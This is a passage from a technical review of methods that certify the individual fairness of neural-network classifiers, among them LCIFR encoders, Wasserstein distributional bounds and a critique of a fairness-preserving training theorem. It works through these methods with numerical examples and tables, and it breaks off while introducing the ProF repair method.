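Ruoss and colleagues designed their method, LCIFR (an acronym of the paper's title), for cases where one organisation prepares data and others use them. For example, a credit bureau might process applicants' records and sell the results to several banks. A data regulator defines which people count as similar. The bureau, as the data producer, trains an encoder f, a network that turns a record x into a list of numbers z = f(x), called the code. Each bank, as a data consumer, trains a classifier that receives z instead of the record.

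The regulator defines similarity with a logical rule φ(x, x′) that is either true or false for any two people. Ruoss and colleagues tested several such rules. One rule for Adult allows an age difference of 2.6 years if both people are under 37 and 5.3 years if both are older. A rule for Law School ranks students by grades within their own racial group. It counts two students from different groups as similar if their ranks differ by less than 24, even if their grades are far apart.

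The producer trains the encoder to give similar people nearly the same code:

if φ(x, x′), then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ τ.

Here ‖·‖ is the largest difference in any entry of the code, and τ is a limit that the producer and the consumer agree on. For each training record x, a gradient search looks for a similar record x\* that violates the limit as much as possible. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce

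max(‖f(x) − f(x\*)‖ − τ, 0).

An encoder that gave everyone the same code would reduce this to zero. To keep the codes informative, the producer also trains a classifier on them and adds its prediction error to the loss.

The gradient search moves in small steps, but the data records race as separate categories. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let the search mix categories, for example 20% of one race and 80% of another. These mixtures don't describe real people, but they don't affect the guarantee, because the proofs come after training and allow only whole categories.

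### Two proofs for one applicant

The producer's proof concerns the encoder. For an applicant x, a MILP solver computes

r = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ over all x′ with φ(x, x′).

The encoding of the rule and the ReLU network is exact. The result can exceed τ, because training does not ensure that the encoder meets this limit for everyone. The producer now knows that the codes of all similar people lie in a box that extends a distance r from z in every direction. The producer then passes z and r to the consumer.

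The consumer's proof concerns the classifier. If the classifier gives z the label y, a second MILP computes the most by which any other label's score can exceed y's within the box. If this maximum is negative, every code in the box gets the label y. The box contains the codes of all similar people, so they all get y. The consumer needs neither the regulator's rule nor the applicant's record.

Suppose a record contains only income q, in units of $100,000, and sex s, with 0 for women and 1 for men. Two people count as similar if their incomes differ by at most 0.1, whatever their sex. The encoder computes

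z₁ = q + 0.1s, z₂ = 0.5q,

and the bank approves applicants with z₁ + z₂ > 0.9. A woman with an income of 0.8 has the code (0.8, 0.4). Among people similar to her, z₁ runs from 0.7 to 1.0 and z₂ from 0.35 to 0.45. The largest deviation from her code is 0.2, so r = 0.2. The lowest corner of the box is (0.6, 0.2), whose sum of 0.8 would mean rejection, so the bank cannot certify her. In fact, the lowest sum for anyone similar to her is 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05, and the bank would approve them all.

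If further training removes s from z₁, r falls to 0.1. The lowest corner is then (0.7, 0.3), with a sum of 1.0, and the proof succeeds. The bank treated the woman fairly both before and after this change, but it can prove this only with the smaller box.

The consumer has to trust the producer. A bank that never sees the record cannot tell whether r is too small, and if it is, the certificate can be false. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the approach fails if the producer is adversarial.

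### Certified people and accuracy

The table shows results for a rule that ignores one or two protected attributes and allows small differences in numerical attributes. The encoders have one hidden layer of 20 units (none for Law School) and produce codes with 20 entries, and the classifier is a logistic regression. "Ordinary" refers to the same system trained without the fairness loss. The certified columns give the percentage of people in the test set for whom both proofs succeed.

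| Dataset | Constant answer | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LCIFR | Balanced accuracy, LCIFR | Certified, ordinary | Certified, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75.4% | 83.3% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 47.5% | 97.6% |
| COMPAS | 55.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% | 62.5% | 30.9% | 75.6% |
| German Credit | 71.0% | 76.0% | 70.0% | 49.8% | 68.0% | 95.5% |
| Health | 68.0% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 76.5% | 24.7% | 97.3% |
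| Law School | 73.7% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 11.6% | 28.9% |

Certificates for ordinary networks are as valid as those for networks trained with the fairness loss, because the same solver checks both. Training with the fairness loss increases the share of people who receive a certificate. On Health, that share rose by 72.6 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. On German Credit, the 95.5% means little because the classifier's balanced accuracy is no better than chance.

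Under a rule that counts two people as similar only if they match on everything except the protected attributes, LCIFR certified everyone in the test sets of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, 99.8% of people in Health and 51.1% in Law School. Deleting the protected columns would have certified everyone in all five without a solver. The encoder is therefore more useful for the wider rule, which deletion does not satisfy.

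Ruoss and colleagues also tested whether one encoder can serve several consumers. They trained an encoder on Health without the labels for patients' medical conditions, then trained classifiers on its codes to predict each of the five most common conditions. Between 86.1% and 98.4% of patients received certificates, depending on the condition. Across these five tasks and the original one, the certified percentage rises steadily as balanced accuracy falls. The classifier with the most certified patients has a balanced accuracy of 56.0% and an ordinary accuracy of 72.4%, which is about what it would achieve by always giving the same answer. Much of the variation in certified percentage may therefore reflect how often a classifier gives the more common answer.

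The consumer can raise the certified percentage by training the classifier to withstand changes of up to τ in the code. This training added at most about seven percentage points for logistic regression. For a classifier with two hidden layers of 20 units on the Health dataset, it raised the certified percentage from 34% to 70.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

The two proofs took between 0.02 seconds per person on Law School and 0.68 seconds on Health. Checking all 43,683 patients in the Health test set one after another would therefore take about eight hours. For an encoder with 200 hidden units and 200 outputs on Adult, under a rule that allows only numerical differences, the exact solver took 31.9 seconds per person and certified 92.6%. A linear approximation took 1.13 seconds and certified 91.4%. The approximation misses a few people who qualify, but it does not certify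 anyone wrongly.

*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to images, using a generative image model to describe the set of similar people.

### The next applicant

Suppose a bank's network approves women who earn more than $50,000 and men who earn more than $45,000. Two people count as similar if they differ only in sex. The bank's test set has 1,000 people, of whom 450 earn $30,000, 100 earn $51,000 and 450 earn $60,000. Changing any one person's sex would not change the decision, so a verifier certifies all 1,000. If the next applicant is a woman who earns $48,000, the network rejects her but would approve a man with the same record.

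The test still provides statistical evidence. If all n people in a random sample pass, one can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of the population would fail. This limit is 0.3% for 1,000 people and 1.5% for German Credit, where LCIFR certified all 200 people in the test set under the rule that ignores only sex. The calculation assumes that future applicants come from the same population. If the bank starts to advertise to people who earn between $45,000 and $50,000, the percentage of unfair decisions could be far higher.

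The bank can also run the check on each new applicant before it announces a decision, and refer anyone who fails to a loan officer. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 system by Mohammadi and colleagues that automates this step. For each query, a MILP solver looks for a counterexample that differs only in the protected attributes. The system may then change the decision so that people who differ only in those attributes get the same outcome. If there is a single yes-or-no protected attribute, the bank can run the network twice instead of using a solver.

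### Populations within a Wasserstein distance

The distributional guarantee of Wicker and colleagues covers changes in the mix of applicants. It limits the average unfairness in every population within a distance γ of the data. In the general definition that Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, give, the distance between populations P and Q is

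Wₚ(P, Q) = min (E[d(x, x′)ᵖ])^(1/p),

where the minimum is over all ways of matching the members of P to the members of Q, and E is the average over the matched pairs.

Take 1,000 people and let d be the difference in income. Raising everyone's income by $200 gives a new population at distance $200. For p = 1, raising the 100 highest incomes by $2,000 each, or the single highest by $200,000, gives the same distance. For p = 2, the three distances are $200, $632 and $6,325. A higher p therefore excludes more populations in which a few people's incomes change a lot.

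In the bank example, the average unfairness in the test set is zero. If γ is $200 and p = 1, incomes can move by a total of $200,000 across the 1,000 people. In the worst population, the 100 people who earn $51,000 move down to $50,000, which uses $100,000. The remaining $100,000 is enough to move ten people from $60,000 to $50,000. At exactly $50,000, a woman is rejected and a man is approved, so the decision now depends on sex for 110 people, or 11%. A bank that promised an average of at most 5% for all populations within $200 would be wrong, even though it had certified every person in its data.

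A distributional guarantee covers future applicants only if their population lies within γ of the sample. A larger γ makes this more likely, but the guarantee must then cover worse populations, so the guaranteed limit rises.

The term "distributional individual fairness" has two meanings. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* uses it for the condition behind SenSeI. That condition matches the population with itself and limits the average difference in score between matched people. Wicker and colleagues use the term for a condition that compares each person in a shifted population with the similar person whose score differs most.

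### The bound for one person

To bound the worst population, a verifier first needs a limit on the score gap between one person and anyone similar. Wicker and colleagues obtain it by enclosing all similar people in a box and applying interval bounds to the network. For a Mahalanobis distance with matrix K, the smallest such box extends from the person by

ε√((K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ)

along each attribute i. If an attribute has zero weight, as sex might, the box covers its whole range.

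*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes interval propagation in terms of the centre μ and radius r of each range. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

Wμ + b and |W|r,

where |W| contains the weights without their signs. Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes

h = ReLU(2q − d + 0.1s), score = 0.5h,

from income q, debts d and sex s. A woman (s = 0) has q = 0.6 and d = 0.3. For people similar to her, both entries may differ by 0.05 and sex may take either value, so the centre is (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) and the radius (0.05, 0.05, 0.5). The weighted sum has centre 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.95 and radius 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2. It lies between 0.75 and 1.15, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the score lies between 0.375 and 0.575. The woman's own score is 0.45, so nobody similar can have a score more than 0.125 away from hers.

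The calculation needs two multiplications per layer, one with W and one with |W|. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the computation. In the global method of Benussi and colleagues, the computation per step of the MILP solver can grow with the cube of the number of units, so doubling the width can make a step require eight times as much. The number of steps can also grow exponentially.

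Wicker and colleagues report certifying and training networks several orders of magnitude larger than those in earlier work. Part of this gain comes from proving a weaker guarantee, since the interval bound covers people similar to one given person, while the MILP covers every pair in the domain. The gain is also larger for training than for certification, because the MILP also gave informative bounds for large trained networks within minutes.

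### Searching for the worst population

The verifier must also decide how far each person in the sample may move. If person i moves by φᵢ, the interval method can use a box that is wider by φᵢ and return a larger bound Bᵢ(φᵢ). For a sample of n people, the problem is then to maximise

(1/n) Σ Bᵢ(φᵢ), subject to (1/n) Σ φᵢᵖ ≤ γᵖ.

Wicker and colleagues use quasi-convex optimisation for the upper bound. A function is quasi-convex if its value between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. Each Bᵢ is quasi-convex because it never decreases as the box widens, but their average need not be. Suppose two people share a total movement of 1 and both bounds grow like √φ. The bounds sum to 1 if one person gets all the movement, but to √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41 if the two split it equally, so their average is not quasi-convex.

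An optimiser may therefore stop before it reaches the worst division, and the result is a valid upper bound only if the optimiser finds the global maximum. Wicker and colleagues compared their computed values with optima found by enumeration, and the computed values were too low in 6 of 15 cases. A low value from this method is evidence of fairness near the data, but a regulator should not treat it as a proof unless a separate check confirms that the optimiser found the global maximum.

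Duality offers a way to avoid this weakness. For any number λ ≥ 0, the average unfairness in the worst population is at most

λγᵖ + (1/n) Σ maxₓ [I(f, x) − λd(xᵢ, x)ᵖ],

where I(f, x) is the largest gap between x and anyone similar. The formula charges a price λ for movement instead of setting a budget, so a verifier can treat each person separately. In the bank example, take λ = 0.0001 per dollar. The first term is 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02. A person who earns $51,000 contributes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because moving $1,000 creates a gap of 1 at a price of 0.1. For everyone else, the price is at least as high as the gap, so they contribute nothing. The bound is 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.11, which is exactly the 11% found above and proves that no population within $200 is worse.

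A poor choice of λ gives a looser bound, but the bound is still valid. For example, λ = 0.001 gives a bound of 0.20. For a neural network, the maximum for each person is hard to compute, so a verifier would have to replace it with a proven upper bound.

### The bound as a training penalty

Certified training adds such a bound to the prediction error:

loss = prediction error + λB,

where λ now sets the weight of fairness. Wicker and colleagues tested three versions of B. F-IBP uses the interval bound for each training record, while L-DIF and U-DIF use a lower and an upper bound on the average unfairness in the worst nearby population.

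In the example with one hidden unit, removing the weight of 0.1 on sex reduces the radius of the weighted sum from 0.2 to 0.15 and the limit on the score gap from 0.125 to 0.075. Lowering the weight of 2 on income would also reduce the limit, but income may be needed to predict repayment. The penalty acts on every weight that widens the range, so it can reduce accuracy even after sex no longer influences the score.

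Certified training is more common in work on robustness, where researchers often use different bounds for training and for the final check. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), loose interval bounds are preferred for training because they are easier to optimise. Verifiers that split a problem into cases tend to use tighter bounds. A developer of a fair classifier could likewise use the interval penalty to shrink the ranges during training. An exact solver could then certify people for whom interval arithmetic is inconclusive.

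As with MILP training, the guarantee comes from a separate check on the final weights. The check covers each person individually, or the whole sample if the guarantee is distributional.

### Causal distances

Ehyaei and colleagues extend the Wasserstein approach to cases in which sex affects the other attributes. In one of their examples, men's education value is 1 higher than women's, and income depends on sex plus twice the education value. A man with values of 1 for both education and income would have values of 0 and −2 if he had been a woman with the same underlying talents. If distance is the sum of the differences in education and income, these two versions of the same person are 1 + 3 = 4 apart, and an ordinary fairness condition would hardly compare them.

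Ehyaei and colleagues use a distance that removes the effects of sex from the other attributes and compares what remains, so the two versions are at distance zero. Many earlier duality theorems required different records to have a positive distance, but they prove a version without this requirement. For linear classifiers and linear causal relations, they also derive an exact formula for the worst average loss, so training needs no search for the worst population. For other models, the formula is an approximation whose error shrinks with the square of γ, and it does not provide a proven bound for a neural network.

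They tested logistic regression on Adult and COMPAS with 100 random seeds. Compared with ordinary training, their method lowered the percentage of people for whom a similar person gets a different label, and accuracy was slightly lower. The results depend on the causal model, which they estimated from the data as a set of linear equations. If that model is wrong, the method may protect the wrong pairs of people.

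Another recent paper, *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), applies Wasserstein distances to group fairness. Its certificates limit differences between groups when the population shifts.

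## A theorem that gradient updates preserve fairness, and what its proof shows

A network trained with a penalty on unfairness still has to be verified after training to prove that it is fair. Zhang and Sun want to make this last check unnecessary. Their method starts from a network that a verifier has proved fair, then trains it in a way that, according to their theorem, preserves its fairness. If the theorem holds, the final network satisfies attribute-flip fairness for every possible input, however large the network is.

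On their project page, Zhang and Sun describe fairness as an invariant, a property that every step of a procedure preserves. Programmers who build software "correct by construction" prove that a property holds at the start and that no step can break it, so they don't have to test the finished program for it. This approach would help a bank that retrains its network every month, because a certificate for the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones.

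### A starting network that is fair

A network whose weights are all zero is fair because it gives everyone the same score. But it is a poor starting point for training, because units that begin with identical weights receive identical updates and so stay identical. Zhang and Sun therefore suggest random values close to zero, such as setting each parameter to e⁻¹⁰ or −e⁻¹⁰ (about ±0.000045) with equal probability. Not every such network is fair, so they check the initial network with Fairify, the SMT-based verifier of Biswas and Rajan.

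Their networks have five hidden layers with 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 units. Fairify proved all six starting networks fair over the whole input domain. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same answer, measured on the full dataset for Bank Marketing and on Ruoss and colleagues' test sets for the others.

| Dataset | Boxes | Time for the proof | Accuracy at the start | Constant answer |
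|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16,000 | 38.1 min | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Bank Marketing | 510 | 4.2 min | 71.0% | 88% |
| German Credit | 201 | 2.3 min | 75.55% | 71.0% |
| COMPAS | 14,000 | 12.0 min | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Health | 6,400 | 14.9 min | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Law School | 13,394 | 14.5 min | 73.7% | 73.7% |

On four datasets, the starting accuracy is identical, to the last digit, to that of a constant answer, so these networks almost certainly give everyone the same label. The suggested starting values would have this effect if all inputs lie between 0 and 1. The weighted inputs to the output unit would then add up to at most about 0.00000001, while the unit's constant term is 0.000045 or −0.000045, so the sign of the constant term would decide everyone's label.

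The other two accuracies are harder to explain. The 75.55% on German Credit cannot come from a single test set of 200 people, because each person counts for half a percentage point. It would also make the untrained network as accurate as a fully trained one. The 71.0% on Bank Marketing is far below the accuracy of always answering "no". It equals the accuracy of giving everyone the same answer on German Credit, so the entries may be in the wrong rows. Fairify's proofs do not depend on these figures.

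Zhang and Sun compare the proof for Adult with an attempt to verify AC-7, a trained network with the same number of hidden units. In 178 minutes, Fairify checked only 21 of AC-7's 16,000 boxes, finding counterexamples in 15 and leaving 6 undecided. That is more than eight minutes per box, compared with about a seventh of a second for the starting network. Fairness is easy to prove for a network that has not yet learned to distinguish between people, so the guarantee for the trained network depends on whether training preserves fairness.

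### Fairness from layer to layer

The next lemma is that if no unit in the last hidden layer changes its output when the protected attribute s changes, then the network's output does not change either, because the output unit takes input only from that layer. The lemma is correct and holds for any weights.

The reverse does not hold, since two units can both depend on s and cancel each other out. A single unit in the first hidden layer computes ReLU(wx + vs + b), where x is the rest of the record. Its output is unaffected by s only if v is zero or the unit outputs zero for every possible person. Unless effects cancel in a later layer, a fair network therefore has no working connection to s.

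### Two conditions on the gradients

Training changes each parameter in proportion to a gradient, which measures how strongly the output or the loss responds to that parameter. Zhang and Sun's third lemma starts from a fair network with output f and states two conditions for a parameter θ. Either the gradients for the different values of s cancel,

Σₛ ∂f(x, s)/∂θ = 0 for all x,

or they are all equal,

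∂f(x, s₁)/∂θ = ∂f(x, s₂)/∂θ for all x, s₁ and s₂.

According to the lemma, if every parameter meets at least one of the conditions, the network is still fair after the update.

The proof handles the two cases separately. If the gradients cancel, it argues that the parameter does not move, because the update is proportional to their sum. If they are equal, it considers the difference between the outputs for two values of s,

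g = f(x, s₁) − f(x, s₂).

This difference is zero before the update, and its gradient is zero too. The best linear approximation therefore gives zero after the update.

The argument for gradients that cancel works only if each person appears in the training data with every value of s and always with the same label, but real records contain one value of s per person. For the single unit f = wx + vs + b, with s = −1 or +1 and all three parameters at zero, the gradients of f are x for w, 1 for b and s for v. The gradients for w and b do not depend on s, and those for v are −1 and +1, which sum to zero, so every parameter meets one of the conditions.

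Suppose we now train this unit for one step on two people with x = 0, one with s = +1 who repaid a loan and one with s = −1 who did not. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the usual loss, the step leaves w and b at zero but raises v to 0.005. The output is now 0.005s, so the predicted label depends only on the protected attribute. This result is exact and involves no randomness. Adding a copy of each person with the other value of s and the same label would have kept v at zero.

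The linear approximation causes a separate problem. Zhang and Sun allow units to compute any function of their inputs and parameters, so one may choose f = θ + θ²s. At θ = 0, both outputs are 0 and both gradients are 1. If an update raises θ to 0.01, the output becomes 0.0101 for s = 1 and 0.0099 for s = −1. The approximation puts the difference at zero, but it is 0.0002. A difference this small can change the label of people close to the cutoff.

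The lemma also assumes that two people get the same score, but Fairify proves only that they get the same label. For example, a network that outputs 0.1 + 0.01s approves everyone, so Fairify would prove it fair, although its scores differ by 0.02. If training then gives x a weight of 1 and changes nothing else, the output becomes x + 0.1 + 0.01s, and the decision depends on s for everyone with x between −0.11 and −0.09. The suggested starting values of ±0.000045 have the same weakness, because they make every weight on s small but not zero.

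### Randomised response

Zhang and Sun try to make the gradients cancel by adding noise to the protected attribute. They use randomised response, a technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Chance alters some of the answers, so no single answer gives a respondent away. In training, whenever the program processes a record, it keeps the true value of s with probability

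p = e^γ / (e^γ + |S| − 1),

where |S| is the number of possible values. Otherwise it picks one of the other values at random. The rest of the record and the label stay as they are.

The number γ controls the amount of noise. With two possible values, the program keeps the true one 95% of the time if γ = 3, 73% if γ = 1 and 50% if γ = 0, in which case the altered entry contains no information about the person. To protect several attributes, a developer can combine them into one. For example, two sexes and five races give ten values, each with a probability of 10% at γ = 0.

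Before training, the developer is supposed to solve a set of equations for γ that make the average gradient zero. For the single unit above, the gradient for v is the altered value of s. For a person whose true value is +1, its average is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which is zero only if p is one half. The same is true of a deep network whose weights on s are all zero. The gradient for each of these weights is s times a factor that depends only on x, so unless that factor is zero, the equations hold only at γ = 0. The method therefore has to replace the protected attribute with a coin toss. Zhang and Sun do not report which γ they used in their experiments.

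Even the coin toss fails if the data record s as 0 and 1, as many datasets do. On average, the gradient for v is then proportional to p for people with s = 1 and to 1 − p for people with s = 0, and no γ makes both p and 1 − p zero. Suppose 25% of the labels are positive, as in Adult, and training starts with all scores at zero. With γ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first update moves v to −0.00125 on average. The developer would have to recode the attribute as −1 and +1 before training, as Zhang and Sun do in their two-valued example.

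The main theorem is stricter than the lemma because it requires an average gradient of zero for all the parameters of the units concerned, including the constants. No γ could meet this requirement, since the gradient of an active unit's output with respect to its own constant is 1 whatever the noise. On a more generous reading, the theorem requires cancellation only for the weights on s, as the lemma does, and the other parameters need only have the same gradient for every value of s.

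### One update in numbers

Under the generous reading, the theorem concludes that after one update the network is "expected to be individually fair". This expectation is an average over the random draws, so it would be a guarantee only if every draw led to a fair network.

Zhang and Sun give no worked example, so this one applies their batch size of 64 and learning rate of 0.01 to the earlier unit f = wx + vs + b, where s is −1 or +1. The unit approves everyone with a score above zero. Training starts with v = 0, so the unit is fair, and with scores so close to zero that every predicted probability of repayment is one half. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the label, which is −½ for people who repaid and +½ for those who did not.

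To get a record's gradient for v, the program multiplies this number by the altered value of s. A coin toss decides that value, so each record contributes −½ or +½ with equal probability, and the average is zero, as the theorem requires. The mean of 64 such contributions has a standard deviation of 0.5/√64 = 0.0625. Multiplying by the learning rate gives a standard deviation of 0.000625 for the update to v.

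After the update, v is exactly zero only if 32 of the 64 contributions were positive. The probability of this is

C(64, 32) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 0.10,

where C(64, 32) is the number of ways to choose 32 records out of 64. About nine times out of ten, v is no longer zero. A person with the record x then has the score wx + b + v if s = +1 and wx + b − v if s = −1. The two scores have opposite signs, and lead to opposite decisions, whenever

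|wx + b| < |v|.

Suppose that x is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵ˣ). The first update then raises w to about 0.0022 on average. With v at 0.000625, the decision depends on s over more than a quarter of the range of x. This share shrinks as w grows towards 5 in later updates. But with fresh coin tosses at every step, v keeps fluctuating instead of settling at zero, with a standard deviation of about √(0.01/(2 × 64)) ≈ 0.009. At w = 5, the decision would still depend on s for roughly 0.18% of people.

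Zhang and Sun address the randomness with Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a random quantity strays far from its average. In their version, the probability that an update exceeds a threshold τ is at most

(σ²/n) / τ²,

where σ² is the variance for a single record and n is the number of records sampled. They argue that a large enough n keeps the exceptions rare. In the example, σ is 0.005. For the formula to guarantee that v moves by more than 0.0001 in at most 1% of first updates, n must be 250,000, almost eight times the number of records in their version of Adult.

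Even that would only narrow the band of people the network treats unfairly. Exact fairness requires a threshold of zero, where the formula gives no limit. Larger samples also make the contributions less likely to cancel exactly. Increasing the sample from 64 records to 6,400 lowers the chance that v stays at zero from 10% to 1%.

Training takes many updates, about 40,000 for 100 passes through Adult. The theorem assumes that the network is fair before the update, so once an update makes v nonzero, the theorem does not apply to the next one. Zhang and Sun's final proposition, which they do not prove separately, states that a network that is fair before training with their algorithm is "guaranteed" to be fair afterwards. The argument fails in moving from "expected" to "guaranteed", because individual draws can be unfair even when their average is fair.

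### What exact preservation requires

In the single-unit example, suppose x can take any value in a range and the network approves some people and rejects others. If v is not zero, changing s changes the label for values of x near the cutoff, so a procedure that preserves fairness exactly must keep v at zero. The network is then f = wx + b, which is also what the bank would get by deleting s.

There are two exceptions. A network that gives everyone the same label can be fair with a small v, like the starting networks. And if x takes only certain values, such as whole years of age, the band may contain none of them. Neither exception helps the theorem, because a useful network has to use both labels and nothing in the training procedure keeps people out of the band.

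A small change to the algorithm would make the proposition true. For each record, the program could average the gradients for s = −1 and s = +1 instead of tossing a coin. If all weights on s start at zero, the two gradients for each of these weights differ only in sign, so they cancel. The weights therefore stay at zero after the first update and, by the same argument, after every later one. All other parameters receive the same updates as they would without s.

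This proof covers networks of any depth and needs neither a solver nor an approximation. But the method produces the same network that the developer would get by deleting the column and training from the same starting weights. It also takes twice as many gradient calculations, and proxies still influence the network.

Zhang and Sun's pseudocode allows repeating the random draws several times and averaging the gradients before each update. The average would approach the exact mean as the number of draws increased. But each repetition requires another pass through the records, and their training took only about 2% longer than ordinary training, so they are unlikely to have averaged over many draws.

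Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023) reach a similar view of strong noise in a paper on privacy, *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*. They trained classifiers on data in which the same form of randomised response had altered the protected attribute. They note that sufficiently strong noise is equivalent to removing the attribute from the training set, and that proxies can still produce differences between groups. In one experiment, adding noise to the protected attribute alone reduced the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions from 0.23 to 0.15, and altering other sensitive attributes as well eliminated it.

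Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, look for the noise that best weakens the link between a protected attribute and the labels in the training data. They prove that randomised response never strengthens this link, measured by the largest difference between two groups' shares of positive labels. A coin toss removes the link but, as they point out, offers no utility, so they fix the level of privacy in advance and look for the best noise at that level. For an attribute with two values, the best noise is a coin toss for members of the larger group and weaker noise for members of the smaller one. At a privacy level of ε = 1, the smaller group's entries stay correct 82% of the time.

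Both papers deal with group fairness, and neither guarantees individual fairness. They do suggest that randomised response, unlike deletion, can let a bank study differences between groups without knowing any one person's group, because applicants alter their own entries at random before sending them. The privacy guarantee holds even if the network the bank trains on those entries is unfair.

### Evidence from the trained networks

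Although the proof fails, the trained networks may not be badly unfair. If γ was close to zero, training probably gave s little weight, and for many purposes the resulting network may be close to one trained without s. In Zhang and Sun's flip tests on the test data, no one's label changed for any of the nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Their method also needs no solver during training, and they applied it to a network with about 8.4 million parameters, far larger than Fairify can handle.

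But the tests cannot replace the missing proof. Zhang and Sun report Fairify's verdicts only for the starting networks. They consider the trained networks already proven fair and present the flip tests as a further illustration. In the single-unit example, the decision depends on s for 0.18% of people at the end of training. A test on 200 people, the size of the German Credit test set, would find none of them about 70% of the time.

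Random sampling is also a weak way to find rare violations. Ma and colleagues tested repaired networks with uniform sampling and with four tools that search for people near the border between labels. They found that the tools exposed defects more effectively, especially on German Credit, where some networks that other methods had repaired produced more counterexamples than the originals.

An auditor could sometimes establish fairness by reading the weights. In Zhang and Sun's standard network, a protected attribute with a single input column has 64 weights, one for each unit in the first hidden layer. If all 64 are exactly zero, the network is fair, and the proof takes one line. Otherwise, the auditor needs a verifier such as FairQuant. A developer who finds that these weights are small can also set them to zero, which would give the network the guarantee the theorem was meant to provide,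 and then measure its accuracy again.

### Updates that stay inside a certified region

A later method limits which weights training can reach, so it doesn't have to infer guarantees from averages. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region of weights in which every network has a required property. Training can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as each update ends inside the region. Never updating the network would trivially satisfy their definition, so they search for the largest region they can certify.

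The region is usually a box that gives each weight θᵢ a lowest and a highest permitted value. Interval bound propagation, applied to ranges of weights instead of inputs, gives an upper limit on how badly any network in the box can perform on a set of records. The program enlarges the box by gradient steps and raises a penalty whenever the limit is too high. Because these steps may overshoot, it computes the limit again for the final box. During later training, it moves any weight that leaves its permitted range back to the nearest end of that range.

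For the single unit, this approach could guarantee a small gap in scores. The scores for s = −1 and s = +1 differ by 2|v|, so a box that keeps v between −0.025 and 0.025 limits the gap to 0.05 after every update, whichever samples are drawn. To guarantee identical labels, the box would have to fix v at exactly zero, which again amounts to deleting s.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not test fairness. Their experiments concern accuracy on earlier tasks, such as recognising digits or hate speech, after a network has learned new ones. They also state how much certainty a finite sample provides. If the property is an average of values between 0 and 1 over N randomly chosen people, then with 95% confidence the true average exceeds the certified one by at most

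√(ln 20 / (2N)).

For a sample of 10,000 people, the allowance is about 1.2 percentage points. To promise that at most 5% of applicants face a decision that depends on sex, a bank would need a certified limit of 3.8% on the sample. The allowance never reaches zero, so this kind of calculation cannot prove fairness for every possible input. To prove that, the interval bounds would have to cover all inputs as well as all weights in the box.

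The bounds become looser in deeper networks, and the ranges in the early layers loosen them most. The certified box can therefore become so narrow in those layers that their weights can barely change. This could help fairness because the weights on s are in the first layer, but it would also restrict the weights on income and debts, which are in the same layer. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act by trial and error, and computes the largest certified box around the weights of a policy that is already safe.

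*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) builds the constraint into the network as a differentiable layer. Its guarantees cover only group fairness. For individual fairness, Ma and colleagues also use gradient steps to reduce the influence of the protected attribute, but they note that a fixed number of steps does not guarantee success, and they use a solver for the proof.

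## Repairing a trained network with a proof

As Zhang and Sun point out, verification provides guarantees but doesn't make a network fairer. If a verifier finds counterexamples, the bank still has an unfair network and may be unable to retrain it, for example if it bought the network from another firm and the training data are private. Some researchers therefore change the finished weights until a proof of fairness succeeds. Among recent tools, ProF, by Ma and colleagues, solves for new weights that satisfy the fairness condition, while FaVeR adjusts the weights gradually and runs a verifier after each round.

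### Narrowing the features

ProF starts from a repair set of 100 random training records. The person in each record has a set of similar people, who differ in the protected attribute and, in some experiments, slightly in one other attribute. The aim is to give everyone in each set the same label. The network's hidden layers turn a record into features, and the final layer turns the features into a score.

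ProF changes the hidden layers first. For each of the 100 sets, it uses interval bounds to compute a box that contains the features of all similar people. It then reduces the following sum by gradient descent:

average of (current width of box / original width) + prediction error.

The width of a box is the total length of its ranges, and the prediction error is computed on at most 500 training records. The first term starts at 1 and would reach 0 if similar people had identical features. In the experiments, the boxes shrank steadily over 200 steps while the prediction error hardly changed. Some boxes may still contain features that lead to different labels, so ProF then works on the final layer.

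### Solving for the final layer

A MILP solver looks for the smallest change to the weights wⱼ and the constant b of the final layer:

minimise Σ|Δwⱼ| + |Δb|,

subject to the condition that, in each of the 100 sets, either the lowest score is at least zero or the highest is below zero. One yes-or-no variable per set records which label its members get. The problem therefore has 100 such variables, however large the network is.

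A solution always exists, because setting all weights in the final layer to zero gives everyone the same label. The solver can therefore always produce a proof for the 100 sets given enough time, but the repaired network may be useless. A small change to the weights is more likely to preserve accuracy, and how small it can be depends on how precisely ProF bounds the features.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with the small network from the first section, which computes

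h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂.

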